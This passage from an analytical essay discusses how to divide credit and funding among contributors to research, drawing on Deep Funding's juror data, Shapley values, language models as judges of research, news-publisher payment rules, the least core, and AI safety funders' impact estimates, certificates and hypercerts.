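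Jurors agreed more often when comparing dependencies than when comparing main projects. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), a separate study of 611 of the votes, looked at pairs that exactly two jurors had judged. The two jurors chose the same project in 63% of 60 pairs of main projects and 89% of 28 pairs of dependencies. Many of the dependency comparisons are easy because dependencies range from vital libraries to minor scripts, while the main projects are all important. With so few pairs, the true rates could plausibly be about 51% to 74% for main projects and 73% to 96% for dependencies.

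If every pair has a right answer and each juror independently finds it with probability p, two jurors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 60% of the time, each juror is right about 72% of the time, and a majority of five would be right about 87% of the time. Adding jurors would therefore help a lot if the disagreements are random mistakes, but much less if jurors want different things from Ethereum, which Niemerg thinks explains some of the disagreement.

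The study also found little sign that jurors who took longer gave better answers, and concluded that jurors should make more decisions, faster. But it measured time by the gap between votes, which includes typing. It also had no correct answers to compare the votes with, so it could only check whether slower jurors gave different answers.

### How much more valuable

The organisers turn the jurors' ratios into weights by looking for values that fit all the answers as well as possible on a logarithmic scale:

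$$\log w_i-\log w_j\approx\log r_{ij}$$

where r_ij is how many times more valuable a juror thinks project i is than project j. The median ratio that jurors stated was 5, but the median ratio between the fitted weights was only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold.

Disagreement about which project is more valuable could explain most of this gap, even if no juror exaggerates. Suppose ten jurors all say that one of two projects is five times as valuable as the other, but seven favor the first and three the second. Averaging their answers on a logarithmic scale gives a ratio of 5^0.4, or about 1.9. If jurors generally split 70 to 30, two chosen at random would disagree 42% of the time, close to the observed rate. So the low figure of 1.8 may partly reflect uncertainty about which project is more valuable, and doesn't show that the projects are nearly equal.

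Extreme answers can also distort the allocation. One juror said that Solidity was 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers combined this with the other jurors' answers, Solidity received roughly 25% of all the money. Niemerg points out that the juror may not have intended this, because the app never showed jurors the consequences of their answers.

The formula determines how far one answer can move the result. If two jurors say 5 and a third says 999, averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 29. Huber loss, which the organisers adopted for the market, penalises small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size. If errors count as large above a factor of 2.7, it would give about 8. The median would give 5. But Huber loss doesn't guarantee sensible weights. David Gasquez, a contest winner, notes on his *Deep Funding*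 page that the pilot gave 30% to the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals, and that jurors didn't find the scale of the weights reasonable.

### The second round of judging

Niemerg's new app, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025. It gave jurors short AI-written descriptions of each project, let them skip comparisons, and asked them to pick their top three projects before comparing pairs. Jurors liked the descriptions best. After about three months, around 50 people had logged in and roughly 20 had completed every step.

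Most of the data came from people the organisers already knew and had messaged personally. Almost all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who leads the programme, sat with a project's developers or called them. These sessions produced the best data, but would be hard to repeat for hundreds of projects. Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle was a lack of motivation, not the app, and suggests paying only projects that have sent someone to take part. This would bring in people who know the software well, but they would also be judging their own projects.

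Verdict also shows jurors which project an AI model would choose and by how much. Niemerg based these suggestions on weights that Gasquez had produced earlier, and told the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. If jurors agree more often in the second round than in the first, it may be because they followed the same suggestions. Scoring contestants against the jurors also becomes less informative, because a contestant's earlier weights helped shape the jurors' answers.

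Even the lists of packages needed a lot of work. Automatic records include everything a program installs, down to the dependencies of its dependencies, so developers in the trial had to compare vital libraries with formatting tools. Niemerg started with 13,099 pairs of a project and a dependency, and used an AI agent to remove pairs in which the project didn't use the dependency directly. He reports that this removed roughly 79% of the pairs and left 5,314. These figures conflict, because leaving 5,314 means removing only 59%. Removing 79% would have left about 2,750. The count of 5,314 is probably correct, because one contest entry refers to a graph of 3,677 dependencies, more than 2,750 pairs could contain.

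Another AI model proposed weights for the remaining dependencies, and developers typically corrected four to seven of them. The model was instructed to consider how hard it would be to replace a dependency and how much work the project would have had to do without it. These instructions are closer to Shapley's question than anything the jurors had to answer.

### Whether anyone can check the weights

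The contest entries in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* show that the jurors' answers leave many of the weights undetermined. The released data for the second round had 171 comparisons, which covered 59 of the 98 repositories. One entrant fitted weights to those 59 and had to guess the other 39. In the entrant's three final versions, those 39 received between 18.85% and 24.5% of the total, or about $66,000 to $86,000 of the $350,000.

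Another entrant found that the dependency graph, which can show where money may flow, did not predict the jurors' weights. A score based on how many important projects depend on a repository had a correlation of −0.13 with the jurors' ranking, which is close to no relationship. Jurors valued clients and technical specifications most, and other software rarely lists those as dependencies.

Models can be quite good at predicting what people will decide. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* describes a side contest to forecast how the money in Gitcoin's previous series of grants would be divided. The best of 11 models had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for a model without useful information. But a model that perfectly predicted an unfair division would get a perfect score.

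Gasquez makes a similar complaint about Deep Funding, that nobody can test whether the weights are good once they are set. He asks for predictions that could show the scheme is no better than its alternatives. He also wonders why the organisers don't base payments directly on the jurors' comparisons. With 98 projects and enough comparisons to connect them, this would be simpler and remove the influence of market liquidity. Models seem more useful for the thousands of dependencies, which are too many for jurors to compare.

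### Dependencies that are ideas

Safety research has no equivalent of a software package list, which must be complete for the program to run. U's analysts could leave out the conversation that gave them their method, and their paper would read just as well. Each addition to the list would also reduce their own share, so they would have a reason to leave some out. Owocki suggests passing money along scientific citations, but reference lists omit conversations, failed experiments and access to models. Gasquez raises the possibility of including research papers that influenced a program's design, but so far this is only an idea.

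Yeung and colleagues' general design includes a share for unknown dependencies, which would suit research better than software. A funder could hold back a tenth of a prize for a year and pay it to people who show that the study relied on their work. The design also separates a project's own contribution from its dependencies, so a funder could ask about L's originality without first agreeing on who L had learned from.

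Having fewer items to compare would also help. Ten studies make 45 pairs, which one expert could judge in about two hours at the trial's median of 2.8 minutes per comparison of main projects. Several experts would have to judge each pair, because shares in a joint study may be close together. L's share of 45 is only 1.5 times I's 30. The median fitted ratio in the trial was 1.8, and jurors there often disagreed about which project ranked higher.

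A funder could also ask the jurors whether a study by L and I would be worth more than one by L and U, and by how much, instead of asking whether L or I deserves more credit. The answers would fill in the value function, from which the funder could calculate Shapley values. In the study by L, I and U, six of the seven coalitions have some value, which makes 15 pairs to compare. U alone is worth nothing, which a ratio can't express, so the funder would need to ask about it separately.

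Live Bitcoin News reports that Buterin likes the emphasis on merit in Deep Funding, his own idea, but thinks it suits a "stable era" in which many people agree to put money into a single mechanism. A few safety foundations with similar aims might reach that agreement more easily than the Ethereum community would. They would still have to recruit expert jurors, many of whom would work for the groups they were judging.

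## Language models as judges of research contributions

A language model could do the jurors' work. It can answer thousands of questions a day, and it doesn't work for any of the groups it judges, though one of them may have built it.

Sana Ebrahimi, Suraj Shetiya and Abolfazl Asudeh try this on research articles in *From Citations to Contributions*, where they divide the credit for an article between its own ideas and the works it cites. In principle this is a cooperative game whose players are the article and its references. But an article with 40 references has about 2 trillion coalitions, and only the full one has ever existed, so nobody can observe what the article would have been without a particular reference. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore drop the value function and divide the text instead.

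### Credit for passages of text

Their method starts with 100 points for the whole article. A language model distributes these among the sections, and then distributes each section's points among its subsections and paragraphs. The result is a tree in which a part v of a larger part u receives

$$\sigma(v)=w(u,v)\,\sigma(u)$$

where σ is a part's points and the weights w under each u add up to 1. The program asks each question five times and averages the answers.

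The model then estimates what percentage of each paragraph's value comes from cited work and divides that percentage among the references. References that appear together in one passage get equal shares. A paragraph without references counts as entirely original.

Suppose Ines adapts K's method, as in the earlier example, and her article also cites a survey that made no difference to her work. The points might fall like this:

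| Part of the article | Points | Ines's own | K's paper | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Methods: adapting K's method | 20 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Methods: new work | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 18 | 4 |

The Shapley value would give Ines and K 50 each, because neither's work was worth anything without the other's, and the survey would get nothing.

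K gets so little here because the program credits Ines with all 40 points for the experiments. It does this because the experiments contain no references, even though the model's instructions define original value as whatever would survive without the cited works. By that definition the experiments have no original value, since Ines would have had nothing to test. This rule also gives her a reason to cite less, because she would keep all 100 points if she removed every reference.

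### Passing credit along citations

Ebrahimi and colleagues extend the method to a collection of articles, much as Deep Funding passes money from a program to its dependencies. The difference is that each article starts with one unit of credit of its own. The credit that reaches article d is

$$M(d)=1+\sum_{u\text{ cites }d}\sigma_u(d)\,M(u)$$

where σ_u(d) is the fraction of article u's credit that goes to d. Article d keeps its original fraction of M(d) and passes on the rest.

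In a collection of three, Ines's article keeps 0.78 and passes 0.18 to K's paper and 0.04 to the survey. K's paper then has 1.18. If it is 90% original and cites only the survey, it keeps 1.062 and passes on 0.118. The survey cites neither of the others, so it keeps its full 1.158. The three scores add up to 3, the number of articles.

The total stays constant only if no credit leaves the collection. In a trial with 17 papers on AI, the published scores add up to 12.95, presumably because the rest went to works outside the 17. A 2014 paper on machine translation received 47.5% of the credit that passed between papers, although only three of the others cited it. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, with six citations, received 12.2%. The highest total score went to a paper that none of the others cited, because most of a paper's score is the model's estimate of its originality.

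Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that the tree satisfies three properties, which they describe as similar but not identical to Shapley's axioms. Efficiency carries over directly, since the paragraphs' points add up to 100. Under their additivity property, several passages together receive the sum of their separate points, which is true by definition. Shapley's additivity axiom is about adding two value functions, and the tree has no value function. The third property, that a section's points equal the sum of its parts' points, is not one of Shapley's axioms. They offer no version of symmetry or the null axiom. Without the null axiom, a contribution that adds no value can still receive points, as the survey did with its 4 points.

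### How closely the models matched people

To test the method, people scored 50 papers that they had written or whose field they knew. They divided 100 points among each paper's main sections, based on how much of the contribution they thought would be lost without each one. These scores are estimates of counterfactual impact scaled to a fixed total, as in the rival rule that failed additivity. The same people later scored the sections again, which shows how much their own judgements varied.

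The table compares each set of scores with the first human scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the two sets have the same order of importance, and 0 means there is no relationship. The last column shows how many points out of 100 would have to move to make the two sets identical.

| Source of the scores | Rank correlation | Points to move |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, second time | 0.89 | 13 |
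| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.87 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.80 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.67 | 25 |

Qwen3 1.7B was the best of eight models small enough to run locally, and beat a Qwen3 model with more than twice as many parameters. The larger models agreed with the annotators nearly as closely as the annotators agreed with their own repeated judgments. But nobody measured whether two experts would agree.

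A simple baseline that scored sections by length was also hard to beat. Its scores needed slightly fewer points moved to match the human scores than Qwen3 1.7B's did, though it ranked the sections less well. It matched Claude Sonnet's scores better than any of the small models did. Long sections are often the important ones, but length can't help with a contribution like L's, because one sentence may be enough to say that the laboratory gave access to the model.

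Agreement was much lower for references. Each annotator named the four references that a paper most depended on. On average, Claude Sonnet's top four included 1.72 of them and GPT-OSS's included 1.32. Four random choices from a list of 40 would include 0.4, so both models did clearly better than chance. When annotators were later shown four of a model's suggestions, they said in about 78% of cases that they would add at least one to their own list, and in about 21% of cases that they had overlooked something important. Annotators may sometimes have accepted a plausible suggestion out of politeness. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the original answers for their evaluation.

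For payment, each reference's exact share of the credit matters more than which references rank in the top four. The small models' shares were closer to Claude Sonnet's than the shares from the length baseline or from a second baseline that counted mentions. But the annotators never scored individual references, so this shows only that the models divide credit similarly.

### Judging the value of safety research

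The tree gives every article the same 100 points, whether it is a breakthrough or a mistake. A funder who wants a value function has to know how much each piece of research is worth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge this for AI safety.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores.

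At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, even less often than the jurors in Deep Funding's trial. Recordings of their discussions help explain why. In 17% of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion can fix. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

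Discussion alone didn't increase agreement between the two pairs of researchers, which was 49% afterwards. But when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and their preference counts as the right answer. Other researchers would agree with that preference an estimated 77% of the time, but this estimate often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

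The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. None of the other models did clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

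Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 percentage points. Fable 5's overall accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Better instructions and more computing may therefore close part of the gap.

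A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Judging finished research might also be easier than judging a proposal, because the results are known. But most entries in a value function describe studies that never happened, so a funder would have to judge something much more like a proposal. Baig and colleagues also left out pairs with similar scores, but a funder would need to make such close comparisons, because even small errors in a value function change the shares.

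Language models' judgments of research can be tested against citations, without expert opinions. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but it also suggested that citation speed may be a flawed measure of quality.

### Three value functions for the same answer

A model with perfect judgement would still need a definition of what makes a coalition valuable. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, show how much this definition matters. They ask how an AI company should pay news publishers whose reporting it uses to answer questions, and break each answer into separate facts and comments.

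Suppose an answer worth 60 contains two facts. Publisher A reported the first, and B published it later. Only C reported the second. The Shapley value divides the 60 differently depending on what each coalition of publishers is worth.

| What a coalition is worth | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for each fact it can supply | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 30 for each fact it reported first | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 if it can supply both facts, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

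The first row is equal counting, as in the "full credit" game for coauthors. In the second, B is a null contributor because reprinting a fact never adds anything. The third has the same structure as the glove market, with C as the owner of the only left glove. All three rows satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, so the axioms give no reason to choose one over another.

Mobius and colleagues connect the rules through an imaginary reader who takes the sources one at a time and credits each with whatever it adds to her satisfaction. Her satisfaction after reading a fraction x of the facts is x^α. With α = 1 and a random order, every new fact is worth the same, which gives the first row. Keeping α = 1 but reading the sources in order of publication gives the second row. If the order is random, the shares move towards the third row as α grows, because an incomplete answer becomes worth less. At α =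 2, for example, A and B get 12.5 each and C gets 35. The exponent α represents how much the buyer values a partial answer, so it can't be estimated from data about the publishers.

They applied the rules to 1,974 answers about the war between Iran and the United States, based on questions that people typed into a search engine during one hour in June 2026. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each fact or comment. Established news organisations received 41.9% of the money under equal sharing, 46.3% to 49.6% when only the first report counted, and 49.6% under the all-or-nothing rule.

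The totals for the last two rules are similar, but about a third of all the money would go to different publishers. Paying only for first reports left 34.6% of the publishers with nothing. One specialised website rose from 95th place under equal sharing to 4th, probably because its recorded publication times were too early. The all-or-nothing rule pays for being irreplaceable, which means a publisher can gain by wording a common fact so unusually that the software doesn't recognise it as the same fact.

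These differences nearly vanished when the calculation included only the articles that the search engine retrieved for each question. Most facts then seemed to have a single source, and payments were about the same under every rule. A funder who considers only the groups named on a study can make the same mistake, because each group will look irreplaceable if nobody asks who else could have done its part.

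The choice also affects how replication is credited. Suppose group I publishes a test result and two other groups later confirm it. If every group that can supply the result counts equally, group I's credit falls to a third once the others confirm it. If only the first report counts, group I keeps all the credit and the other two get none for checking. A funder who values the confirmation has to assign it a separate value.

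### The least core

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) studies a similar problem, how to divide credit among people whose work a language model reads before it produces an answer. It uses the core instead of the Shapley value because, under the Shapley value, some contributors might withdraw their work if they could earn more as a separate group.

The core would prevent it, but is often empty. They therefore use the least core, which makes the worst underpayment of any coalition as small as possible. If x_i is contributor i's share, the problem is to find

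$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }S$$

with no negative shares. When any two of three teams can do a job worth 90, for example, the least core gives each team 30. Every pair then receives 60 instead of the 90 it could earn, a shortfall of 30, and any other division would leave some pair worse off than that. If several divisions have the same smallest shortfall, Harris and colleagues choose the most equal one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared shares. This version satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except additivity.

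Here a computer can check the value function. A language model tries to answer a question from a given set of documents, and a language model then grades the answer as right or wrong in a second request. But with 32 documents there are over 4 billion sets, and each puts a condition on the shares. The program therefore starts with a few sets, finds the best shares for those, and searches for another set that these shares give too little credit. It adds that set and repeats until it finds no more. The search can be random, or a language model can suggest sets that seem to get too little credit.

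The usual method checks 4,096 random sets, which takes 8,192 requests. On one collection of questions, the new program with random search did equally well with a median of about 2,200 requests. Across the experiments, it used 3 to 17 times fewer requests. When a model suggested the sets, the median was 64 to 145 requests, but the shares were usually less stable. In those runs, up to 47% of the documents that contained the whole answer received nothing. With the usual method, only 3.6% of such documents received nothing, but 72% of the irrelevant documents received a share.

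Even the better results were far from stable. On that collection, the shortfall was about 0.64 of the total value, after leaving out the worst 1% of cases to allow for grading errors. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable when documents can replace each other. If three documents each contain the full answer, at least one must receive a third or less of the total value, although it would be worth the full amount alone, so the shortfall is at least two thirds.

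Errors in the value function can also do a lot of damage even when they affect a tiny share of coalitions. Suppose a result needs all of the first 16 contributors out of 32, and the other 16 add nothing. If a model's estimates wrongly imply that the other 16 could also produce the result by themselves, the estimates are wrong for fewer than one coalition in 65,000. But the smallest possible shortfall rises from 0 to half the total, and the least core gives half of the credit to people who added nothing. The Shapley value does the same. (The formula for this example in Harris and colleagues has "and" where the result requires "or".) However, if the estimate for every coalition is within δ of the truth, a least core division based on those estimates has a worst shortfall at most 2δ above the smallest possible one.

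For L, I and U, the most equal division in the least core is 30 each. L and I could produce 60 without U, which is what they receive together, so nobody has a reason to leave. But L gets no credit for being worth more than U to every possible partner. A funder might accept such a division to keep a group together while its members can still leave, but it would be a poor record of who contributed what to a finished study.

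## Impact certificates and counterfactual estimates in AI safety funding

AI safety funders usually ask what their own money or programme added, and rarely divide credit for a finished study among groups like L, I and U. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, estimates in its *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than six times as much as the next largest funder. Manifund warns that its list of the main funders may count some money more than once, because some funders give through others.

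### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has modelled what training programmes add to the field. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool). A participant's expected total is

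$$Q=s\,a\int_0^{60}h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,q(t)\,dt$$

where s converts the person's likely job into research scientists and a is ability. Under the integral are hours of research, relevance, productivity, a discount for later work and the probability of still working in AI. The programme's benefit is the expected total with it minus the expected total without it, which is its counterfactual impact.

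In the Center's simplest example, a $200,000 programme trains ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, with a career that starts in two years and ends in 60. Without the programme, they would work on subjects irrelevant to safety. Before discounting, each adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years, so the programme adds 11.6.

The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
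|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

The Center describes most of the inputs as first guesses. It values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, and it estimates that switching between two plausible views about which subjects matter could change a result a thousandfold.

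It also warns that the models may miss interactions between programmes. A student might attend the fellowship, join the student group at university and then receive a stipend. If each programme's estimate assumes the student would still have taken part in the other two, all three estimates may count the same later career.

### One career and three programmes

A member of Coefficient's staff argued in 2026 that more people should do "capacity-building", which means bringing others into the field. They reasoned that you can nearly double your impact by persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on safety. That is a fair reason to persuade the friend, but the friend will also count that career, so the two of you would claim credit for three careers when there are only two.

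The evidence for the argument includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They named the four most important influences on their careers. University groups appeared in 25% of the answers and 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, in 20%. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient's capacity-building team was funding.

Counting each respondent once stops the team from claiming credit for the same person twice through two of its own grantees, but it doesn't show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. The sample also leaves out most people who attended a programme and then chose other work.

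In a hypothetical example, Nora attends a university group, a weekend workshop and a research fellowship, and then spends 20 years on safety research. A funder who knows her well estimates how likely she would have been to enter the field without some of these programmes.

| Programmes attended | Chance of entering | Expected research years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2 |
| Group | 25% | 5 |
| Workshop | 10% | 2 |
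| Fellowship | 40% | 8 |
| Group and workshop | 40% | 8 |
| Group and fellowship | 85% | 17 |
| Workshop and fellowship | 55% | 11 |
| All three | 100% | 20 |

She would have produced 2 years in expectation without any help, so the programmes have 18 to divide.

| How the programmes report it | Group | Workshop | Fellowship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claims the whole career | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
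| Counterfactual impact | 9 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 18 |

Careful counterfactual estimates remove most of the excess, but their total is still a third too high. The estimates can also all be zero, as for Newton and Leibniz, if any one of the programmes would have been enough to bring Nora in. A funder who cut all three on that basis would lose 18 years of research. If one funder pays for all three, it can instead treat them as a single programme that added 18 years.

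These shares leave out Nora, who did the research. If we count her as a fourth contributor and assume that nothing would have happened without her, she receives 9.75 of the 20 years and the three programmes together receive 10.25. Training programmes have little reason to propose counting her, since it reduces their combined share.

Funders' claims to credit overlap in the case of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Before starting Apollo, its founder received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and took part in MATS, a mentoring programme. Coefficient cites his story in its case for capacity-building. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists Apollo among the funder's early successes, but acknowledges that Manifund's $335,000 followed $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

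### Certificates and hypercerts

An impact certificate turns such a claim into something people can own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014. A project's founders sell shares in the good it will do, and investors buy them hoping that a "retroactive funder" will pay more if the project succeeds. In Manifund's example, an investor pays $3,000 for half the certificates in a forecasting model. The model later helps hospitals in a pandemic, a foundation values the work at $18,000, and the investor sells for $9,000. On Manifund, the investor can use the $6,000 profit only for charity.

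David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, introduced a more detailed version, the hypercert, in a 2022 talk. A draft white paper by the Hypercerts Foundation (2023) followed. It names AI safety as one area for their use, with the goal of preventing existential risks from AI. A hypercert is a digital token with six fields, which the study by L, I and U might fill in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
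| Contributors | L, I, U |
| Scope of work | Tests of whether the model helps plan cyberattacks |
| Time of work | January to June 2026 |
| Scope of impact | All |
| Time of impact | From January 2026, with no end date |
| Rights of owners | Public display of support, retrospective rewards |

People can own fractions of a hypercert. L, I and U could give a funder 10% in return for a grant and keep 90% to divide or sell later. An owner who wants to be the final buyer can "retire" a fraction so that nobody can sell it again.

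None of the fields records how valuable the study is. The white paper leaves that to evaluators, who can disagree. In its example, a hypercert records that someone protected 200 trees. The project says this removed 5 tons of carbon dioxide, but an auditor who finds some of the trees unhealthy says it removed 4.

The fields don't specify what fraction each contributor deserves either. L, I and U could divide the token by their Shapley values, which would give them 50%, 33⅓% and 16⅔%. They could also split it into equal thirds, or let L take most of it because L has the best lawyers. The ledger would record any of these divisions in the same way.

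The white paper forbids hypercerts from overlapping, so that nobody can sell the same claim twice. Enforcing this takes some effort, because two people can describe the same work in different words. The Hypercerts Foundation proposed search tools to help evaluators find these overlaps.

Even perfect enforcement wouldn't stop people from counting the same benefit more than once. L could issue a hypercert for access to the model, I for the tests and U for the analysis. These hypercerts wouldn't overlap, because they cover different work. But if three buyers each paid the counterfactual value, they would again pay 150 in total for a study worth 90. Nora's three programmes could also issue separate hypercerts and each count her career as the benefit.

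According to the white paper, owners can merge hypercerts because work can be worth more together than apart. Merging gives buyers a single item to value, but the owners still have to agree on their fractions. The Shapley value can help them only if they have a value function.

### GiveWell's dilemma

Certificates can also help two funders who disagree about where money should go. In 2014, a donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6 million that season, while the donor favoured $8 million. GiveWell expected SCI to reach $6 million with the donor's gift included. If the donor had kept quiet, GiveWell would have recommended another $1 million from other people and SCI would have had $7 million, so disclosing the gift in effect moved $1 million away from SCI.

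Sempere, who had argued in 2019 for maximising Shapley values, suggests a solution in *Shapley Values II*. The first step is to value what each side would have done alone. The gain from cooperating is whatever the two achieve beyond that, and the Shapley value splits it equally. With G for GiveWell and D for the donor,

$$\varphi_D=v(D)+\tfrac12\bigl[v(GD)-v(G)-v(D)\bigr]$$

The two sides then trade their shares of the credit.

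Sempere first assumes that the donor would have achieved nothing without GiveWell's research, so the two get equal credit for each dollar the donor gives to SCI. After giving one dollar, the donor can give a second or use it to buy GiveWell's half of the credit for the first. SCI does its most urgent work first, so credit for the earlier dollar is worth more, and the donor buys it. GiveWell passes the money to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. If the donor repeats this for the whole million, each charity gets $500,000. In 2014, GiveWell also chose to split the difference.

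The division changes when the two sides value the charities differently and the donor could have done some good alone. In Sempere's second example, an extra dollar to SCI is worth 2 to the donor but 0.5 to GiveWell, and a dollar to GiveDirectly is worth 1 to both. Without GiveWell's research, the donor would have given the million to a weaker charity, and that gift would have been worth 0.2 million to the donor and 0.1 million to GiveWell.

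If the donor gives X million to SCI, the gain from cooperating is 2X − 0.2 by the donor's values and 0.5X − 0.1 by GiveWell's. GiveWell would sell its half of the credit for 0.25X − 0.05, and the donor would pay up to X − 0.1. They settle on the midpoint, 0.625X − 0.075. Since the gift and the purchase must add up to the million,

$$X+0.625X-0.075=1$$

so X is about 0.66. SCI receives $660,000 and GiveDirectly $340,000.

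The answer depends heavily on what the donor would have done alone. If the alternative had been a charity as good as GiveDirectly, worth 1 to both sides, the price would be 0.625X − 0.5 and SCI would receive about $920,000. A donor who wants more money for SCI therefore has reason, like U, to exaggerate how good the alternative was. Sempere admits that nobody can observe a world without GiveWell.

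A more basic difficulty is that GiveWell had already published its research when the donor called, so the donor could have used it without telling anyone. Agreeing to the trade leaves the donor worse off than doing that. The arrangement makes more sense for two funders who will deal with each other every year and would both suffer if they started hiding their plans.

### What happened when people tried certificates

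The first trial on Manifund was a round of small grants for forecasting projects in 2023, run with the blogger Scott Alexander. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says he promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful projects and that investors backed 18 projects. Some collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others rose in value far above what investors had paid. Five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy at the median valuation. According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, the round paid out $31,000.

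Manifund considered this a success because every step worked, but suspected that the projects were weaker than those in Alexander's earlier round of ordinary grants. It then tried to sell certificates for entries in Open Philanthropy's $225,000 essay contest on AI. This effort included only five essays, and none won. Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects in 2023, including $45,000 (about 2%) through certificates.

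The main obstacle was finding someone to pay for completed work, since most donors want to fund work that hasn't happened yet. Good investors were also scarce, because they need the same skills as grantmakers. Projects also took months to produce anything a buyer could judge.

Alexander's next round was much larger, but it was a poor test of certificates because investors were choosing from projects he had already declined to fund. He gave $1.35 million in direct grants to 33 projects, and the other applicants could then try the impact market.

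AI Safety Impact Markets, which Dawn Drescher co-founded, focused on small safety projects that large funders don't have time to review. Under its later name, AI Safety GiveWiki, it recommended projects by combining the donation records of more than 200 people with later evaluations. About 50 donors with combined budgets of $614,401 said they wanted to use its recommendations. The site told donors that registering their past gifts would probably shift less than a tenth of this money. In April 2024, Drescher announced in *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact* that the site would cover all causes again, after only nine months devoted to AI safety.

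Little enthusiasm for impact markets remained by 2026. Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* begins with a conference session on their future that nobody signed up for, although several of the idea's best-known supporters were speaking at the event. It concludes that small trials weren't worth the complication and doesn't mention hypercerts. Its author still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and plans demonstrations with pretend money.

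In the meantime, Manifund encourages founders to start ordinary companies. Small funders can then buy shares, and a large funder can reward good work by awarding a prize or investing at a higher price. This would need no new legal instrument, but it suits a single organisation better than a joint study, because L, I and U would have to set up a company together and agree on their shares before they started.

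A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that much of the work such a market pays for would have happened anyway, and that people won't change their plans for a reward that may never come. Both are problems for any scheme that pays for finished research, including one based on Shapley values.

### Projects that might do harm

Certificates can also reward people for taking risks with other people's safety. Suppose a team wants to publish a new way of attacking AI systems, in the hope that developers will fix the weakness. The project costs 10 and is equally likely to do 60 units of good or 100 units of harm, so its expected value is −20 before costs. An investor who buys all the certificates for 10 can sell them for 60 if the project does good. If it does harm, the certificates are worthless, but the investor doesn't have to pay for the harm. The investor's expected profit is 0.5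 × 60 − 10 = 20, so the project gets funded.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) tentatively concludes that launching such markets would do more harm than good. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about markets for risky projects and about decentralised markets, which no accountable person can shut down. The Hypercerts Foundation accepts part of the argument and says in its white paper that nobody should use retrospective funding where serious harm is possible, because an open system can't fine people afterwards. It also doesn't let a hypercert exclude a project's negative effects, although those effects can't push the price below zero.

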